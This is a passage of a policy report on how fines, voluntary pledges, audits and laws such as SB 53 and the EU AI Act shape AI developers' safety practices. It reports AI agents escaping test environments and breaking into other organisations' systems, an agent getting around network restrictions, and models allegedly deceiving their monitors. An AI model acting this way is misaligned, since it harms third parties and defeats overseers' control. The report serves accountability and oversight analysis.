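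Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied fully from January 2018. It required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for failing to maintain a proper system for handling complaints. Facebook made its complaint form hard to find and reported complaints about only 1,704 posts in the first half of 2018, while Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints. The number of complaints was therefore a poor measure of how much illegal content each network carried.

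Measures of hate speech itself are more encouraging. Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko, in *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021), compared German Twitter users with Austrian ones, whom the law did not cover. Tweets about migration became less hateful in Germany relative to Austria, while tweets on other topics showed no such change. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees also fell more in places where more people followed the far right on social media, which is where the law should have mattered most. The reduction was about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. This is a small reduction, but in physical harm, and the law hardly ever led to a fine.

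These cases suggest that technology companies respond most to penalties where regulators keep watching and can easily see the result. They don't support the claim that the companies are too rich for penalties to influence. Anyone can see an illegal post, but a poorly tested AI model can look the same as a well-tested one until something goes wrong. AI developers also face far smaller penalties under California's SB 53, which caps them at $1 million per violation, than companies face under any of these laws.

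### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry offers the strongest precedent for peer pressure among companies that could all suffer from one disaster. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Even a well-run company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this situation.

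The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) responded to this fear with regular inspections. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant and give it a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where those whose plants got poor grades have to face their peers. Chemical executives in Responsible Care, by contrast, had only their own assessments to discuss when they met.

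Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from peer pressure, because every American nuclear company joined INPO, leaving none for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules over the same period.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leaders a scathing assessment, and in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. Private criticism became much more effective once the plant was earning nothing and couldn't reopen without the regulator's permission.

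Insurance gives INPO further influence. Nuclear companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. This is close to the arrangement Shavell thought could work, because INPO lets the insurer see how careful each company is. Federal law also makes companies share the cost of each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator must contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. But the act caps the industry's total liability, so the judgment-proof problem remains for the worst accidents.

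AI developers resemble the nuclear companies in that there are few of them and a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on all. But INPO began with an agreed standard of good practice, much of it borrowed from the US Navy's nuclear programme, and AI developers have no such standard. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s were also regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without helping a competitor, and their customers paid for safety improvements through regulated electricity prices. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and American AI developers have no federal equivalent.

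Companies can become safer when they face competition. Around half of America's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety improved at these plants afterwards. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had more to gain from preventing the faults that stop it than the utilities had. An AI developer usually faces the opposite incentive, because it loses revenue when it holds a model back for more testing. That would change if a regulator could take an unsafe model off the market.

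## What have AI companies done under voluntary commitments and public pressure?

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, so binding rules were expected from the start.

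### How well did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. Because the commitments were often vague, the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company earned a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with the other two researchers.

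The companies scored 52% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps them market the models.

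A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it, and it has good reason not to publish details of its security. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

A high score doesn't prove that a company is careful, either. A company may get a point for describing a mediocre test, but gets none for thorough testing it doesn't disclose. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for watermarking audio and images even if those companies made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

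The scores therefore measure compliance on paper more than changes in practice. They also can't show what the promises caused, because the study has no scores from before the companies signed or for companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, what they have done to fulfil it and whether they would have done it anyway.

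### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model. Outsiders can easily check part of this promise, namely whether each company published a framework by the deadline.

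The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, regularly asks outside experts to grade AI companies. For its latest ratings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows their grades for each company's safety framework.

| Company | Promised a framework at Seoul? | First framework published | Grade for framework, July 2026 |
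|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | May 2024, days before the summit | C |
| Meta | Yes | February 2025 | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | None | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | None | F |
| Alibaba | No | None | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F |

Five of the seven signatories in the table have published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories has. The pledge may have led Meta and xAI to publish their first frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed. Those five are also the only American companies in the table, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The other two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, have missed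 the Seoul deadline by more than a year without any formal penalty.

The grades also suggest that publishing a framework may change little. xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step higher than Alibaba, which has none. The graders found that xAI had no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about release, so the company doesn't have to do anything in particular when a model crosses one. They advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisers, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before that use becomes widespread. A few days after the ratings came out, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during internal testing, so the advice about internal use addressed a real weakness.

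No company earned more than a C+ overall, and these grades depend heavily on the judgement of the experts, some of whom lead organisations that campaign for stricter rules. Mistral told AFP that the criteria don't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, which may have lowered their grades.

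### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were not adequate for the risks of its models. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the third version, which replaced the earlier policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

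Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and take the lead, and the world might be no safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held a version of this view in November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A conditional promise has some merit, because a company is more likely to keep it than one that could ruin its business.

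If every company adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause, since only one developer can have a significant lead at any time, and none would have to if the leading developers were close together. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases citing competitors. Its graders called this a "moving goalpost". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

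Russell's wording overstates the change, since a company that drops a promise to pause can still decide to pause. But a pledge of this kind doesn't constrain a company until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. Anthropic removed the pledge as its models were becoming much more capable, when the pledge was most likely to start limiting what the company could do.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

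The best evidence for voluntary restraint came a few months later. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to have broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Over the following months, the companies slowed some of their work, though no authority had ordered them to. The table lists these events in order.

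| Date in 2026 | What the companies did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations |
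| 12 September | Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him | Researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about AI |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | An OpenAI agent had got around network restrictions on 20 September |
| 28 September | News emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |
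| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | Public concern was rising, but the president opposed binding rules |
| 16 November | OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators | Evaluators and companies had spent weeks negotiating over access and publication |
| 30 November | Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public |

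OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These are the companies' own accounts, but they are more believable than an ordinary safety announcement because the companies admit to costly mistakes. The pauses also went beyond paperwork, since a developer that stops training loses time to its rivals, and its expensive computers may sit idle unless it finds other work for them.

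It is much less clear that the pauses made anyone safer. The September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, so the August measures had not solved the problem. They may still have prevented something worse, but nobody outside the company has enough information to tell.

The pauses were also short. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi describes in *AI #195* as level with Anthropic's best new model on one index of ability. Customers therefore waited only a month or two for a newer model after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have used that time to fix the fault its tests had revealed, which is what a safety test should achieve, but the release of a later version doesn't prove that it did.

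### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he ruled out a safety incident as the cause, so this delay is harder to explain as an emergency measure. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

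Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would extend it if the safety work had not progressed enough by January. But outsiders can't easily verify the delay. Only Anthropic knows whether it would have been ready to start in November, and a company whose plans had slipped for other reasons could present the delay as caution. The transfer of more than 100 people should be easier to check, particularly for an evaluator with access to the company.

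InfoCom also reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help develop its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a less reliable secondary account, this rule is already in force and Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released two new models earlier that month, so any halt was very recent.

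Amodei wants Congress to make the waiting period 60 to 90 days for everyone. The voluntary period at his company, Anthropic, is between a sixth and a quarter as long. Competition plausibly explains the difference. If so, the difference is a measure of how much caution a sincere company may give up when its competitors don't have to wait.

### Have the companies let evaluators in?

An outside evaluator normally receives a finished model, tests it and reports the results. In September, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. They could watch training, question staff and check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

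The negotiations went less smoothly. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. That concern is reasonable, but information about how a company trains a model may be both a trade secret and essential for judging the risk. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information without seeking approval over whole reports.

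Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which assigned the work to Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies had already set up a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture has a reason to avoid upsetting a valuable partner, even if its staff do honest work. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit evaluators that would fund the work themselves. InfoCom reported that, by the end of November, Anthropic already had evaluators working with access to the company.

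OpenAI has published more detail about its arrangements, which the commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examines at length. The four evaluators have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.
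- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

OpenAI invited these respected organisations without any law requiring it to. Apollo's terms are better than critics might have expected. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

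But the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Zvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that the company limits which staff they can talk to. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models used only inside the company. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but was given only one training run. None of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Zvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, which is a weaker promise than Altman's.

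In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling confidential information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees less open with evaluators, for whom talking to staff is one of the chief advantages of working inside the company.

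Even with complete access, an honest evaluator could approve a dangerous model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said that evaluators may learn little from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said in the same report that tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

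### What did the White House accord add?

The accord of 29 September is one page long. Its six signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to develop shared standards themselves.

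As a safety programme, the accord closely resembles Responsible Care after the chemical industry added outside certification. That certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. The accord does at least include outside assessment from the start.

The accord also includes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is a weak threat, given that President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". The vice-president also spoke of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A federal task force announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities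 within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so companies will not know until early 2027 whether the administration wants anything more from them.

By early December, the visible progress was mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had promised outside evaluators 17 days before they signed the accord, so it deserves little credit for that promise. The accord's effect would be easier to see at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI if they appointed independent auditors they had not already planned to use.

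### Did persuasion cause the restraint?

The incidents are the most obvious cause of the pauses in August and September. OpenAI and Anthropic each acted within weeks of learning that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's wider pause came within days of another incident. But a break-in also exposes a company to lawsuits, and federal investigators were looking into the industry by the autumn. The pauses show that companies will act without an order when something has gone wrong, but not that they would have done so if there were no courts or regulators.

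Staff pressure is closer to persuasion in the strict sense. Several researchers left Anthropic and spoke publicly about the dangers shortly before Amodei's first essay, and AI company employees added to the pressure with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so their opinions matter to a company even when it disagrees with them. In a passage from his November essay quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practices. This is an executive's anecdote about his own strategy, and Zvi suspects that some recruits say what their new employer wants to hear. The anecdote fits Johnson's study of press releases about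 workplace safety, in which publicity worked best where workers had strong unions. Still, nobody has compared AI companies whose staff are more outspoken with those whose staff are less so, and OpenAI's dismissals show that a company can resist this pressure.

Fear of regulation explains the November measures better than the earlier ones. When OpenAI first paused, Republicans controlled Congress and had largely followed Trump in opposing new rules, though some states had passed laws. The November election gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats have joined calls for legislation. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves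 us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so supporters would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is difficult, though some measures, such as compulsory reporting of incidents to Congress, may have enough support in both parties.

Anthropic is asking for regulation, whereas companies are usually thought to restrain themselves to avoid it. One critic, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that leading developers with large legal teams could write the rules and shut out smaller competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. But Amodei's proposal includes terms that a self-interested company would be unlikely to request, such as keeping companies liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the new rules. Other developers have not rallied behind him, and Terry (2026), in *Dario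 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

Commercial interest may explain more of the companies' restraint than their statements suggest. A model that ignores the limits its users set is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had good business reasons to shelve GPT-6.1. Part of Anthropic's delay was meant to protect model weights, which are among its most valuable property. Its share price rose 5% on the day Amodei published his second essay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. One day's trading, after an unsettled first week on the stock exchange, can't show that investors welcomed the delay. But they evidently didn't treat it as a disaster, perhaps because Anthropic had repeatedly warned them before it sold shares that it would have to balance safety against profit.

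Google faced the same public concern and election result as OpenAI and Anthropic and signed the same accord, but it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This suggests that general pressure isn't enough to make a developer slow down. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI and Anthropic also released models in November, and Google may have taken precautions that it didn't announce. The clearest difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly admitted that their own systems had broken into other people's.

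## What have AI companies changed under laws, regulators and lawsuits?

OpenAI and Anthropic already had legal duties in the summer of 2026, though nobody ordered them to slow down. California's SB 53 had applied to them since January, and on 2 August the European Union gained the power to fine them. So far, these laws have mainly affected what developers publish and report. Companies facing lawsuits or investigations over chatbots and sexualised images made the clearest changes to their products.

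### What do the laws require?

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the heaviest duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a summary of what it can do and how it performed in safety tests. About every three months, they must also send California's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

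The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires every company it covers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An event counts as a catastrophe only if the model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can sue over other breaches.

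New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, though the chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that audits will achieve little if auditors check only the paperwork. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

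In the EU, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents and address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), a power comparable to the American nuclear regulator's ability to close a plant.

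SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules all penalise companies, not their executives. SB 53's penalties, set out in the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), apply only to a "large frontier developer".

### How much does a violation cost?

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The table compares this with the other penalties for a company earning $65 billion a year.

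| Law | Maximum penalty | How long the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 8 or 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue, here $1.95 billion (or €15 million if that is higher) | 11 days |

The company in the table earns $1.25 billion a week. If holding a model back for a week cost it 1% of that, or $12.5 million, the delay would cost more than twelve times the most California can charge for one violation. A company that cared only about profit would therefore launch on time even if it were certain to pay the penalty. A 0.65% chance of paying the EU's maximum fine would be enough to make the same company wait. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company that breaks several rules in California could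 owe several million dollars. Legal costs and bad publicity might also matter more to the company than the penalty.

An analysis for the California Legislature shows that the bill's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill. Even $10 million would be only 81 minutes of revenue for the company in the table, so the original penalty would not have been large enough to deter it either.

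A year later, California adopted a law to protect children who use companion chatbots. According to TCPAWorld's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an intentional violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. These penalties grow with the number of victims, whereas SB 53 penalises a company for each duty it fails to meet, such as publishing a document or keeping to its own framework. Under the chatbot law, families can also sue for actual harm.

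### Did companies behave differently once SB 53 took effect?

The leading American developers had all published safety frameworks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, so the law can't be the reason they have them. But under the law, a large developer can now owe a penalty if it doesn't follow its own framework.

SB 53's enforceable safety frameworks are an advance on voluntary promises, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, but it had made the pledge riskier to leave in place, because breaking it could now lead to a penalty as well as embarrassment.

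The first public test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk it rated as high. According to Fortune (2026), the company's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI didn't seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

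OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in a safety report published with the model.

An unclear promise doesn't constrain a company much if the company can decide its meaning when it releases the product. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that OpenAI's alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. He also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. But a judge might well accept OpenAI's reading, and the complaint doesn't show that the model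 was dangerous.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that month that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By early December, California had announced no penalties under SB 53. Prosecutors may have had good reasons for their silence, but it leaves other developers without the signal that American paper mills got when the state fined a neighbouring mill.

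SB 53 did make the complaint more serious, because it allowed the Midas Project to ask the state to investigate OpenAI rather than only accuse the company of breaking a promise. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's purpose as having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Companies have begun to disclose, but outsiders have seen little sign that public bodies are checking.

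California may also struggle to find independent people to do it. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. Such moves can help a regulator understand the companies, but they also show that companies and regulators are drawing on the same small pool of experts.

### Why didn't SB 53 cover the attack on Hugging Face?

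In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California decided that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The reporting threshold depends mostly on physical harm or enormous losses. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but the attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. A third category, models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls, comes closest to covering the attack, though an agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. The attorney general has since alleged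 that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them, which suggests that some other incidents might have qualified.

The gap was partly deliberate. According to the same legislative analysis that records the smaller penalty, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Unlike the aviation reporting system, SB 53 often requires a report only after someone has been hurt, so it is a poor source of early warnings.

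US federal law also has no general rule requiring developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model before it causes concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This rule now covers Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in the autumn, but it would not require disclosure of an alarming test result that cost investors nothing.

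OpenAI did disclose the attack, and later published technical and independent reports on it. It also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company reported these cases itself, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders. Even so, such events seem common enough to study, and SB 53's threshold seems to have kept most of them from the public. The state's published reports will include incidents that meet the threshold only in anonymous, combined form, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so customers and other regulators may be unable to tell which developer was responsible.

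The attack did change the politics of AI regulation in California. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend ways to extend the reporting duty to loss-of-control incidents. He also asked for advice on outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which contained some of the same measures. The agencies had until 16 November to reply, but only the legislature can change SB 53.

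### What is California's lawsuit trying to achieve?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day the recommendations were due. He had announced an investigation in September and demanded documents around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the demand as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models.

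The case relies on general laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading claims about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a community. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

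Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singled out his company over a problem every major developer has found. He has a point, since Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations. But prosecutors have to sue one developer first, and others can learn from the case. Attorney General Bonta's strongest claim is that the attack was foreseeable. In Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. No court has ruled on these claims.

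The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading brochure or instruction sheet as a separate violation, at $1,250 each.

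The court order that Bonta wants could matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, it would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Facebook's experience suggests that an order binding a company for years can have more effect than a single payment, if someone enforces it.

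The lawsuit can't have caused OpenAI's August pauses or its agreements with outside evaluators, which took weeks to negotiate, but fear of legal action may have contributed. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, Bonta said his office had been involved since the start. He had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, so OpenAI had reason to expect his attention as soon as the attack became known.

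Other states also put pressure on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack. OpenAI faced a self-inflicted incident, bad press and several prosecutors at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to its response.

### How quickly has Europe used its new powers?

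The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the security of advanced models and how developers monitor them after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about complying.

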